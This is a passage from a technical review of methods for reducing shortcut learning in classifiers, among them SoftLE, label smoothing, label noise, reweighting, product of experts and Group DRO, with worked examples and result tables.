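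The closest relative of SoftLE works in the opposite direction. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, trained image classifiers with the loss

$$-\big[\,t \log p_y + (1-t)\log p_{\text{extra}}\,\big] ,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the labelled class and $t$ is a running average of the network's own predictions for that class. SoftLE's loss has the same form with $t = 1-s$. But Huang and colleagues give the extra class more probability when the network is *unsure*. If the network's average for the labelled class is 0.97, the extra class gets 0.03 in their method and 0.40 in SoftLE. If the average is 0.5, it gets 0.5 in theirs and nothing in SoftLE. They also use the extra class at test time, to decide which images the network should leave unanswered. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 6.05% on all images and 3.37% when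 the network skipped the 5% it was most inclined to abstain on.

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, found that an extra class can absorb a feature under favourable conditions. They added a smudge to 10% of their training images and gave those images random labels. Their network had an extra output for abstaining, and training penalized its use. At its best point in training, the network abstained on almost all the smudged test images and hardly any others, so the smudge had in effect become its own class. With further training at a lower learning rate, however, the network started to memorize the random labels instead.

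The smudge was useless for predicting the label, so the network lost nothing by tying it to abstention. Under SoftLE, however, the shortcut "not" predicts the dummy class, but it also predicts contradiction better than it predicts the other real classes. The student can learn both links, and the link to contradiction still affects its answers after He and colleagues discard the dummy class.

### Confident examples may simply be easy

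SoftLE assumes that the teacher is most confident where it uses a shortcut. He and colleagues base this on a difference between datasets. When the teacher's training starts to converge, its confidence exceeds 0.9 for more than 90% of the FEVER development set, but only for around 80% of the two FEVER-Symmetric sets. They explain this by arguing that ordinary data contain both shortcut and difficult examples, while the challenge sets contain mostly difficult ones.

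The same figures show that the teacher is overconfident when its shortcut fails. It was right on only 55.1% of the first symmetric set, so even if it was confident every time it was right, it must have been confident and wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. This is consistent with the teacher relying on the claim and making too little use of the evidence.

But SoftLE relies on the reverse inference, that high confidence on a training example indicates a shortcut, and the evidence for this is weak. For example, the hypothesis "The bridge is south of the town" gives no hint of the label on its own, yet a teacher that also reads the premise "The bridge is north of the town" could predict contradiction with 0.99 confidence. SoftLE would soften this label as much as the label of an example that the teacher classified using the word "not".

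The lower confidence on FEVER-Symmetric has other possible explanations. People wrote many of those pairs for the challenge set, and models tend to be less confident on data unlike their training data. The symmetric claims also contain the same telltale phrases as ordinary ones, so a teacher that relied on the claim alone should be about as confident there as on FEVER. The drop suggests that the evidence affects the teacher's confidence as well.

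Another practical problem is that SoftLE probably softens nearly every training label, except for the few examples on which the teacher is less confident. More than 90% of development examples pass the threshold, and the share of training examples is probably at least as high, because the teacher has already trained on those. Confidence regularization with the word-overlap bias model, by contrast, heavily softened only about 12% of MNLI's training labels. Most of SoftLE's softened labels may also be similar, since all confidences from 0.99 to 1 give a shortcut degree between 0.444 and 0.465.

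The formula also doesn't specify whether confidence is the teacher's highest probability or the probability it assigns to the true label. The two differ when the teacher is confidently wrong, such as when it predicts "contradiction" for a neutral pair that contains "not". Using the highest probability would then soften the label of an example that could help the student unlearn the shortcut, while using the probability of the true label, as confidence regularization does with its bias model, would leave that label hard.

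LTGR's shortcut degree was more elaborate than SoftLE's because it was based on which words the model relied on rather than on the model's confidence. Du and colleagues tested its two halves separately. The check for high-scoring words alone gave 57.1% on HANS, and the comparison of early and late training alone gave 56.4%, against 58.0% for both together and 52.2% for ordinary training. A crude score can therefore achieve most of the gain, and confidence might be good enough. However, He and colleagues did not compare SoftLE with LTGR or shuffle the shortcut degrees as Du and colleagues did, so it isn't clear whether SoftLE's gains depend on softening the right labels. They acknowledge that they tried only one way of measuring shortcut degree, and that it needs a fuller analysis.

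### The theoretical argument

He et al. also give a three-step theoretical argument for why SoftLE should work. They divide the input $x$ of an overconfident example into shortcut features $x_b$ and everything else, $x_{-b}$.

The first assumption is that the biased model predicts the true label from the shortcut features alone, so that $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_b)$. This would be true by design for a hypothesis-only classifier, but SoftLE's teacher is an ordinary BERT model that sees the whole input, so this is the same disputed assumption about confidence.

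The second step splits the prediction into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_{-b})\; p(y \mid x_b) .$$

This comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, who used it to justify product of experts. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x_{-b})\; p(x_b \mid y, x_{-b}) .$$

If $x_b$ and $x_{-b}$ are independent given the label, the last factor is just $p(x_b \mid y)$. Applying Bayes' rule again gives $p(y \mid x_b)/p(y)$, up to a constant. Clark and colleagues drop $p(y)$ for MNLI because its classes are equally common.

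Suppose the word "not" alone gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each. The rest of the sentence pair gives neutral 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. The products are 0.16 for contradiction, 0.06 for neutral and 0.02 for entailment, which scale to 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The combined prediction is therefore contradiction, even though the rest of the pair is better evidence and favours neutral.

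Independence given the label is a strong assumption for language. A crowd worker can contradict "the shop is open" by adding a "not", and "the shop is not open" by removing it. So even among contradictions, whether the hypothesis contains "not" depends on the premise.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will often be too strong, and they built a case where it fails. They put one number before each MNLI hypothesis and another after it. In 80% of the examples, the first number matched the label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. The second number showed which group the example belonged to, but the bias model saw only the first. When the first number was random, the model trained with product of experts gave the class it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% expected from a model that ignored it. The main model had learned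 to detect when the bias model would be unreliable and cancel its contribution, which left the main model biased against that class.

If most SoftLE labels give about 0.4 to the dummy class, the classes are no longer equally common, so equal class frequency can no longer justify dropping $p(y)$.

He et al. only assert their third step, which is that softening the label lowers the shortcut factor, so the model must rely more on the other features to keep the product high. This has some basis for product of experts, where training multiplies the outputs of two models and the bias model supplies the shortcut factor. SoftLE, however, trains a single student on the whole input, and nothing in its loss separates the two factors.

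The loss is lowest when the student's output equals the target, for example (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4), so it doesn't reward making the true class as probable as possible either. If the teacher was about 0.97 confident on most contradictions with "not", the student can nearly match their targets by looking only for that word. Softening alone gives it no reason to read the premise. SoftLE's gains more likely come from hard examples keeping their full labels and so having relatively more influence on training. Example weights could also give them that influence.

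### Why begin with hard labels?

He and colleagues tested the switch from hard to soft labels on FEVER, where the student trains for five epochs. They compared soft labels throughout with two schedules that use hard labels for either the first two or the last two epochs and soft labels for the rest. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | FEVER development | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
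|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.6 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| Soft labels throughout | 86.6 | 57.7 | 63.9 |
| Hard labels in the first two epochs | 87.5 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Hard labels in the last two epochs | 87.1 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

Training on soft labels throughout raised accuracy on the symmetric sets by 2.6 and 1.7 points. Training on hard labels first raised it by 5.2 and 4.7 points, so at least half of SoftLE's improvement depends on the schedule. With two hard-label epochs and three soft-label epochs, starting with the hard labels gave 2.5 points more on each symmetric set than starting with the soft ones.

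If models learn shortcuts early, as Du and colleagues found, hard labels in the first two epochs should let the model learn the shortcut just when soft labels could prevent it. He and colleagues nevertheless cite the finding in support of their schedule. They argue that soft labels slow the student's early progress on both kinds of data. In their account, the hard labels let the student use superficial features first, and the soft labels then keep it from relying on them alone.

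The result has at least two other possible explanations. First, a student that starts with hard labels has already learned something of the task when the dummy class is introduced, so it doesn't have to learn both at once. Second, if it has picked up a shortcut by then, the soft labels reduce its confidence. In the "riverside" example, the gradient on the true class was +0.30 because the student had already reached 0.90. If it had started at 0.25 for each of the four outputs, the gradient would have been −0.35, and the first soft-label steps would have strengthened whatever features led to the answer, including any shortcut. A student that starts with soft labels can therefore still learn the shortcut, but it is trained towards a lower probability.

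Earlier methods also delayed the extra class or the change of labels, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 20 epochs without abstention because it was faster, and noted that starting with abstention leads to the same point but takes longer. Huang and colleagues kept the original labels at first because a network's early predictions are too inaccurate to correct them. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, their method had a test accuracy of 89.6% with 20 of these initial epochs, 92.6% with 60 and 88.8% with 100. He and colleagues tried only a two-epoch phase, so it isn't clear whether one or three would work better.

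The ablation is also small. They count 717 and 712 pairs in the symmetric sets, so the advantage of starting with hard labels over using soft labels throughout is about 19 pairs on the first set and 21 on the second. They don't report how much the results vary between runs. They also tried five thresholds between 0.86 and 0.94 and chose 0.88 for FEVER and 0.9 for MNLI because these gave the best debiasing effect. Measuring that effect requires a challenge set, so the reported gains may be somewhat inflated.

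### SoftLE with RoBERTa

He and colleagues repeated the FEVER experiment with RoBERTa-base, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining on more text.

| Model | FEVER development | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 88.1 | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| SoftLE with RoBERTa | 87.9 | 63.2 | 67.5 |

With RoBERTa, SoftLE raised accuracy on the symmetric sets by 4.0 and 2.8 points, slightly less than with BERT. In-distribution accuracy fell by 0.2 points, whereas it rose by 1.9 with BERT, so that rise may be specific to BERT or to the particular run. Better pretraining reduced the shortcut problem, but by less than SoftLE did. Ordinary RoBERTa beat ordinary BERT on both symmetric sets, and BERT with SoftLE scored higher still, at 60.3% and 66.9%.

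The RoBERTa results cover only FEVER, the more favourable of SoftLE's two tasks. With BERT, SoftLE also raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1%, but it clearly lowered in-distribution accuracy on MNLI.

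## Changing labels without a shortcut score for each example

Confidence regularization, LTGR and SoftLE all need a shortcut score for each training example, and an inaccurate score softens the wrong labels. Uniform label smoothing and random label noise need no score because they treat every example alike. Other methods split the classes into finer ones, take part of the target from a second source, or flip a few chosen labels.

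### Uniform label smoothing

Label smoothing changes every label by the same amount, but its effect on training depends on how confident the model already is. When the model already classifies an example confidently using a shortcut, smoothing can make training lower that confidence instead of raising it, as it did for the bamboo-stick hypothesis. Smoothing has little effect where the shortcut fails. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.10, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ changes the gradient on the correct logit from −0.90 to −0.80, which still pushes the model strongly towards the right answer.

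*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect smoothing to help. An information bottleneck keeps as much information about the label as possible while limiting how much it keeps about the input. If green backgrounds go with cows and brown ones with camels, the background adds no information about the label beyond what the animal's shape provides, so a model under such a limit should drop it. Kudo proves that smoothing gives the best possible trade-off for the model's output on the training set, assuming the model can fit any targets and no input appears with two different labels.

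This result doesn't show that smoothing favours the right features. The optimal output depends only on the label, so if a shortcut predicts every training label, a model can produce that output from the shortcut alone. Kudo also points out that the inner layers could keep redundant information even when the output doesn't.

The experiments examine those inner layers. In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and 12 fragments cropped from that digit. The fragments help predict the label only because they come from the digit. Kudo trained one network on hard labels and another with $\alpha = 0.1$, then made heat maps of the image regions that most affected each prediction. The first network responded to both the digit and the fragments, while the second responded almost only to the digit.

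The exception was the digit 1, where both networks responded to the whole image, the smoothed one more so. A straight line might be a complete 1 or part of a 1 or 7. Kudo suggests that the network recognizes a 1 by the absence of curves anywhere in the image. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.99% with hard labels and 98.05% with smoothing. The fragments in the test images also came from the correct digit, so these figures don't measure how well either network would classify images with misleading fragments.

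### When smoothing favours the shortcut

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *For Better or For Worse?*, where they proved that label smoothing can make a linear model rely on whichever feature varies least within each class, even if another feature separates the classes better.

For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the shortcut is always 0.1 times the label. The task's feature always has the right sign, but its size varies from 1 to 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ideal logit gap is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. A weight of 29.4 on the shortcut gives every example exactly that gap. No weight on the task's feature can do this, because its largest gaps are three times its smallest. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pushes the model towards the task's feature instead, because a weight of 1 on that feature gives every example a gap of at least 1, while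 the shortcut would need a weight of 10.

Equal margins favour the shortcut here because it never fails, whereas in Puli and colleagues' example it sometimes failed and equal margins worked against it. For nonlinear models, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the smoothed loss rises with the variance of the outputs within each class. The loss therefore penalizes uneven outputs, but this doesn't determine which features the model uses.

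In their first experiment, they trained a linear classifier to tell photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. They set one colour value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 or −0.1 according to the label, in the training images only. Test error was high at all 20 smoothing strengths they tried, from 0 to 0.75, but much lower with any amount of weight decay. A small neural network showed the same pattern on handwritten digits. Each class had a different faint background colour in training, and they swapped these colours between classes in the test images.

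The range of smoothing strengths included zero, which means hard labels without weight decay, and this failed too. The experiments therefore show that smoothing doesn't remove such a shortcut, but not that it makes things worse. The conditions also favoured weight decay, which works here only if the background colours are faint. With strong colours, the network could use the background without large weights.

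Kudo's results are compatible with these if smoothing favours the most regular feature in each class. Among random fragments, that feature is the complete digit, but in the second digit experiment it is the background colour. Negation words appear in only some contradictions, so smoothing might not favour them. Neither study measured worst-group accuracy, and there seem to be few direct tests of plain smoothing on that measure. Experiments with random label noise provide an indirect test.

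### Random label noise

Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, change some training labels at random and draw the changes again for every batch. Each label keeps its true value with probability $1-\rho$ and becomes any one of the other classes with probability $\rho/(K-1)$. The expected loss on an example with true class $y$ is

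$$-(1-\rho)\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\rho}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k .$$

This is the label smoothing loss with $\alpha = K\rho/(K-1)$. For two classes, $\alpha$ is twice the flip rate, so flipping 20% of the labels is equivalent on average to smoothing with $\alpha = 0.4$. Individual training steps still differ because each uses a definite label that may be wrong, and this extra randomness could lead training to a different solution. If the flips stayed fixed instead, a large network could memorize them.

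Seo and colleagues tested image networks on Waterbirds, on three CelebA tasks with gender as the shortcut, and on FairFace, a face dataset where the task is to predict age and the shortcut is race. They flipped 10% of the labels for Waterbirds and 20% for the others. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Worst group, hard labels | Worst group, noisy labels | Average, hard labels | Average, noisy labels |
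|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 53.2 | 66.9 | 95.1 | 93.8 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 59.6 | 73.8 | 95.5 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, smiling | 88.6 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Waterbirds | 52.3 | 58.2 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| FairFace, age | 16.9 | 18.6 | 52.1 | 53.2 |

Noise helped most with hair colour and pale skin, while lowering average accuracy by about one point. The noise rate mattered little at moderate levels. For hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with 10% noise, 66.9% with 20% and still 60.6% with 40%.

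The evidence is weaker on Waterbirds. The 5.9-point gain is smaller than the difference between this baseline and the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training, and Seo and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. Adding noise to Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training on whichever group has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 77.6% to 84.0%, but lowered it from 72.4% to 70.6% on Waterbirds and from 18.8% to 16.8% on FairFace.

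### Does noise weaken shortcuts more than other features?

Seo and colleagues explain these gains by arguing that noise disrupts spurious correlations more than real ones. A short calculation shows that this can't follow from the flips alone. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and each label flips with probability $r$, whatever the input. The noisy label $\tilde y$ is then $y$ times a random sign whose average is $1-2r$. For any feature $f$,

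$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\tilde y) = (1-2r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y) .$$

Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks every covariance to 0.6 of its original value. A shortcut with a covariance of 0.8 drops to 0.48 and a perfect feature drops from 1 to 0.6, so the shortcut is still 80% as strong as the perfect feature.

Seo and colleagues also compare how much information the noisy label gives about the shortcut with how much it gives about the true label. For hair colour and gender in CelebA, they report that the ratio of the first to the second is 0.187 without noise and lower with it. But if the two classes are equally common and a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels raises the ratio from 0.53 to 0.62. So this measure doesn't establish a general rule either.

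The argument is incomplete without a further premise about how networks learn. One candidate is that label noise, like label smoothing, limits the model's confidence. This reduces the influence of examples the model already classifies correctly using the shortcut, so examples where the shortcut fails matter more. That effect would explain the results on CelebA, but not those with coloured pixels and backgrounds, because the training data in those experiments contained no examples where the shortcut fails.

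### Splitting classes into finer ones

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, keep hard labels but make them more specific. Their method, Learning beyond Classes, splits each class according to the shortcuts that an ordinary trained classifier seems to use. A captioning model first describes every training image, and a program collects the nouns and adjectives as possible shortcuts. For each class and word, the method then compares the classifier's accuracy on images of that class whose captions contain the word, $A_{\text{with}}$, with its accuracy on the rest, $A_{\text{without}}$:

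$$\gamma = \tanh\left|\log\frac{A_{\text{with}}}{A_{\text{without}}}\right| .$$

If the classifier recognizes 95% of waterbirds in images with water and 60% in those without, the word "water" gets a score of 0.43 for that class. Each image receives the scores of the words in its caption, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into $K$ clusters with similar scores, usually three. An image of class $y$ in cluster $p$ gets the new label

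$$g = p + (y-1)K .$$

With two classes and three clusters, labels 1 to 3 belong to the first class and 4 to 6 to the second. The classifier trains on all six labels, and at test time each predicted label is converted back to its original class. The method scores words and images only to form the clusters, and it does not soften any labels.

Zheng and colleagues reason that the finer labels teach the classifier that images with different attributes can belong to the same class. However, a classifier that must distinguish waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land has to use the background. Splitting the classes also does not change how often water and waterbirds occur together. The method breaks this correlation by sampling the clusters within each class equally during training. In their ablation on Waterbirds, equal sampling mattered more than any other component, although removing the finer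 labels also lowered worst-group accuracy.

The full method had large gains over ordinary training, even without any information about the groups. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Learning beyond Classes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 45.7 | 81.2 |
| CelebA hair colour, average | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 66.4 | 87.3 |
| Waterbirds, average | 90.2 | 93.2 |
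| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 40.6 |
| NICO | 42.6 | 65.3 |

ImageNet-9 has nine broad object classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an existing network misclassified them. NICO tests models on objects in both familiar and new contexts. Group DRO, which requires a group label for each training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds. Because of the equal sampling, these results can't be credited to relabelling alone.

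### Targets from a second teacher or from people

The next method is a borderline case, because it does calculate a weight for each example. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, start with a teacher that makes two predictions. The first includes the effect of the shortcut, such as the tendency of questions starting with "is" to have the answer "yes". The second subtracts an estimate of that effect. If the losses of the two predictions are $L_1$ and $L_2$, the student's target is

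$$\frac{L_1}{L_1+L_2}\,y \;+\; \frac{L_2}{L_1+L_2}\,p_2 ,$$

where $y$ is the true label and $p_2$ the second prediction. Suppose the teacher confidently answers "yes" to whether an oven is electric, with a loss of 0.1, but the loss rises to 0.9 without the shortcut. The target is then 10% true label and 90% second prediction. If the shortcut is misleading and the first loss is higher, the true label gets more weight. Confidence regularization would only flatten the teacher's answer, whereas this target can favour a different one.

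Niu and Zhang tested the method on questions about images and on reading comprehension. They report that it matched other debiasing methods on out-of-distribution data with little or no loss of in-distribution accuracy, and sometimes a gain. But for the image questions, they measured in-distribution accuracy on VQA v2, a dataset balanced to reduce the link between questions and answers, so a student has less in-distribution accuracy to lose there than on strongly biased data. The out-of-distribution test used VQA-CP v2, where the most common answers differ between training and test data (for sports questions, for example, "tennis" in training and "baseball" in testing).

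Soft labels can also come from people, as in CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that several people chose for each of 10,000 small photographs. Kudo used it to show that uniform smoothing is no longer the best information bottleneck when people disagree, probably because it ignores which classes look alike. The comparison optimized a table of probabilities directly, so it provides no evidence about shortcuts in a trained network. There is also little reason to expect human disagreement to identify shortcut examples. People would probably agree that the sentence about the woman not taking money for her bamboo sticks contradicts the premise, so its label would stay almost hard.

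### Massaging: flipping chosen labels

Research on fairness has an older and blunter method. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to stop a classifier from learning a link between a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and a favourable decision. Their "massaging" method flips just enough training labels to remove the link. If $d$ is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable labels, and the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, the number of labels to flip in each group is

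$$M = d\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2} .$$

In their example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants are accepted. The acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points, so $M = 0.4 \times 25/10 = 1$. A preliminary classifier ranks the applicants by their chance of acceptance. Massaging then changes the label of the highest-scoring rejected woman (40%) to accepted and the label of the lowest-scoring accepted man (69%) to rejected, which leaves three acceptances in each group. Choosing borderline cases is meant to limit the loss of accuracy.

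Reweighing balances the same table without changing any labels. It gives accepted women a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 2. After weighting, both sexes have a 60% acceptance rate. Sampling achieves a similar balance by duplicating and removing examples. It can choose them at random within each group, or use the preliminary classifier to choose borderline ones, which Kamiran and Calders call preferential sampling.

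They compared the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. Massaging and preferential sampling best combined high accuracy with a small gap between the sexes, while reweighing and random sampling did somewhat worse. For a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap in predictions from 16.48 to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

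Preferential sampling leaves every label unchanged, yet it did about as well as massaging. Both methods act on borderline examples, which may explain their advantage better than the label changes do. Massaging is also harder to justify for dataset artefacts. A past hiring decision may have been unfair, which gives some reason to change it, but the "contradiction" label for the bamboo-stick hypothesis is correct. Flipping that label would weaken its link with "not" by teaching the model a wrong answer, whereas lowering the example's weight would weaken the link and keep the label correct.

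## The case for changing example weights instead

The case for changing weights starts from the view that correct labels should stay as they are. A shortcut comes from how many examples of each kind the dataset contains, even when every label is correct. Soft labels correct for these proportions by making individual labels less accurate. A target of 0.475 for entailment trains the model to assign only that probability to an answer that every careful reader would give. Weights change only how much each example counts. Survey statisticians do the same when they have interviewed too many pensioners, giving each pensioner's answers less weight without editing them.

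Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the distribution of a population where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Weighting each example by $Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$ makes the expected training loss equal to the expected loss in $Q$. The soft labels of confidence regularization, LTGR and SoftLE aren't derived this way. In practice nobody knows $Q/P$ exactly, so reweighting methods have to estimate it, and most of their weaknesses come from the estimate.

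### Weighting by the bias model's probability

The simplest form of example reweighting uses the probability $b_y$ that a bias model gives to the true label. Utama and colleagues write the loss as

$$\ell = -(1-b_y)\log p_y ,$$

where $p_y$ is the main model's probability for that label. An example that the bias model solves with a probability of 0.97 has a weight of 0.03, and one where it gives the true label only 0.02 has a weight of 0.98.

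In the earlier example, 80 of 100 hypotheses with the word "not" are contradictions. If the other 20 are split evenly between neutral and entailment, a bias model that matches these frequencies gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each. The contradictions then have a total weight of 80 × (1 − 0.8) = 16, and the other two classes have 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 each. This lowers contradiction's share from 80% to 47%, whereas SoftLE's labels lowered it only to 71%.

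*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also studies a version that uses the weight $1/b_y$. In this example, that weight gives each class a total of 100, so "not" no longer predicts the class. With only two classes, the weight $1-b_y$ also balances them exactly.

### Product of experts

Product of experts keeps the hard label and gives every example the same weight, but it changes the prediction that the loss judges. During training, the prediction is

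$$c = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b) ,$$

the main model's probabilities multiplied by those of the fixed bias model and rescaled. The gradient on the main model's logit for class $k$ is $c_k$ minus the hard label, so it depends on what the two models predict together.

Suppose the main model still gives each of three classes a probability of one third. If a confident bias model gives contradiction 0.97, neutral 0.02 and entailment 0.01, the normalised product of the two models has the same values. When the true label is contradiction, the gradient on its logit is 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, and the main model hardly changes. When the true label is neutral, the gradient on the neutral logit is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. If the bias model is instead uncertain and gives each class one third, the gradient on the true label's logit is −0.67, as in ordinary training.

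| Bias model | Probability for the true label | Ordinary training | Reweighting with $1-b_y$ | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.97 | −0.67 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Uncertain | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.02 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.98 |

Both methods nearly remove the shortcut example from training. Product of experts also increases the gradient on examples where the shortcut fails, whereas weighting by $1-b_y$ cannot, because the weights never exceed 1. The product-of-experts loss is lowest when the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the bias model's. For the 100 hypotheses with "not", and with no other evidence, the main model would then assign each class a probability of one third.

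Learned-mixin, a variant by Clark and colleagues, adjusts the bias model's influence on each example. It replaces $b$ with $b^{g(x)}$, where the main model learns to compute the number $g(x)$ from the input. At $g=1$ the method is product of experts, and at $g=0$ it is ordinary training. At $g=0.5$, the confident prediction above falls from 0.97 to 0.80. Training could remove the correction by keeping $g$ near 0, so the loss penalises a flat $b^{g(x)}$. Xiong and colleagues found that, with the overlap bias model, learned-mixin kept in-distribution accuracy on MNLI at 84.1% but reached only 65.5% on HANS, against 68.1% for product of experts. With the hypothesis-only bias model, its in-distribution accuracy fell to 80.5%.

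### Fewer effective examples

Down-weighted examples still contain information about the task, and the model loses most of it. A common measure of effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 hypotheses with "not", the effective size is 60 with weights of $1-b_y$ and 42 with weights of $1/b_y$. The $1/b_y$ weights remove the shortcut completely, but they also waste more of the data.

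The loss can be much larger with an automatic bias model. Utama and colleagues set criteria for their bias model's accuracy and confidence. A model that meets them must be both right and confident on about half of the examples or more, and each of those examples then has a weight below 0.1. With their bias model, product of experts lowered BERT's in-distribution accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%, which is 2.2 points lower than with the overlap bias model.

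The gain and the cost are both larger on Quora Question Pairs. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the pairs that are not paraphrases. All the debiased models used the automatic bias model.

| Method | Quora development set | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.9 | 17.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 90.6 | 33.1 |
| Product of experts | 87.7 | 69.4 |

The second column supports changing example weights, since soft labels achieved less than a third of the improvement there. But product of experts also made the model worse at recognizing actual paraphrases, with F1 falling from 87.9 to 77.4 on the Quora data and from 48.7 to 44.1 on PAWS.

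Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost information by annealing. They raised the bias model's probabilities to a power that fell gradually from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescaled them. This lowers a probability of 0.97 to about 0.93, which more than doubles the example's weight under $1-b_y$. For product of experts, annealing raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. They also tested reweighting on Quora with the power falling to 0, which gives all examples equal weight by the end. The model could then still pick up the shortcut late in training, and its performance on PAWS returned to that of ordinary BERT.

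### How far to trust the bias model's confidence

These methods assume that the bias model's probabilities accurately describe the dataset. That is reasonable only if the bias model is calibrated, meaning that its predictions with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Xiong and colleagues examined what happens when the bias model isn't calibrated.

Suppose there are two labels and all the evidence together gives entailment a probability of 0.90, while the overlap shortcut alone should give it 0.80. Dividing the first probability by the second for each label, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, leaves the main model with 0.69 for entailment. If an overconfident bias model gives 0.95 instead of 0.80, the main model gives entailment only 0.32 and changes its answer. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the ideal debiased model departs from the best in-distribution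 answer exactly when the bias model gives that answer a higher probability than all the evidence warrants.

They also prove that, beyond a certain threshold, a larger calibration error makes the debiased model follow the task's own features on fewer examples. The threshold is lower when the right answer is uncertain, as it is in many language tasks. Both results assume that the shortcut and the other features are independent given the label.

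To test the theory, they trained a small linear correction to the bias model's log-probabilities, then ran product of experts as before. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Bias model | Test data | BERT | Product of experts | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI, in-distribution | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Word overlap | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
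| Hypothesis only | MNLI, in-distribution | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI-hard | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Automatic | MNLI, in-distribution | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Automatic | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Claim only | FEVER, in-distribution | 87.1 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 65.9 |

With the overlap bias model, calibration removed almost all of the in-distribution loss. It also improved the HANS result, though by an amount within the spread between runs. Part of the accuracy loss that critics attribute to weighting therefore comes from poorly calibrated probabilities. The automatic bias model is a clear example, because Utama and colleagues had deliberately made it overconfident to identify shortcut examples more clearly.

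The hypothesis-only bias model, by contrast, was underconfident, so calibration made it more confident and in-distribution accuracy fell, as the theory predicts. The recovery on FEVER is harder to interpret because its development set has a different mix of labels from the training set. Calibration also gave inconsistent results on images, and it lowered learned-mixin's accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 62.7%.

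### Weighting groups instead of examples

If researchers know which group each training example belongs to, they don't need a bias model. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of groups with high recent losses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that this isn't enough on its own because a large network can memorize a small group, after which the group's loss is low and its weight no longer matters. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine the method with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C=1$, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The constant has no gradient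 of its own, but it gives the smaller group more weight.

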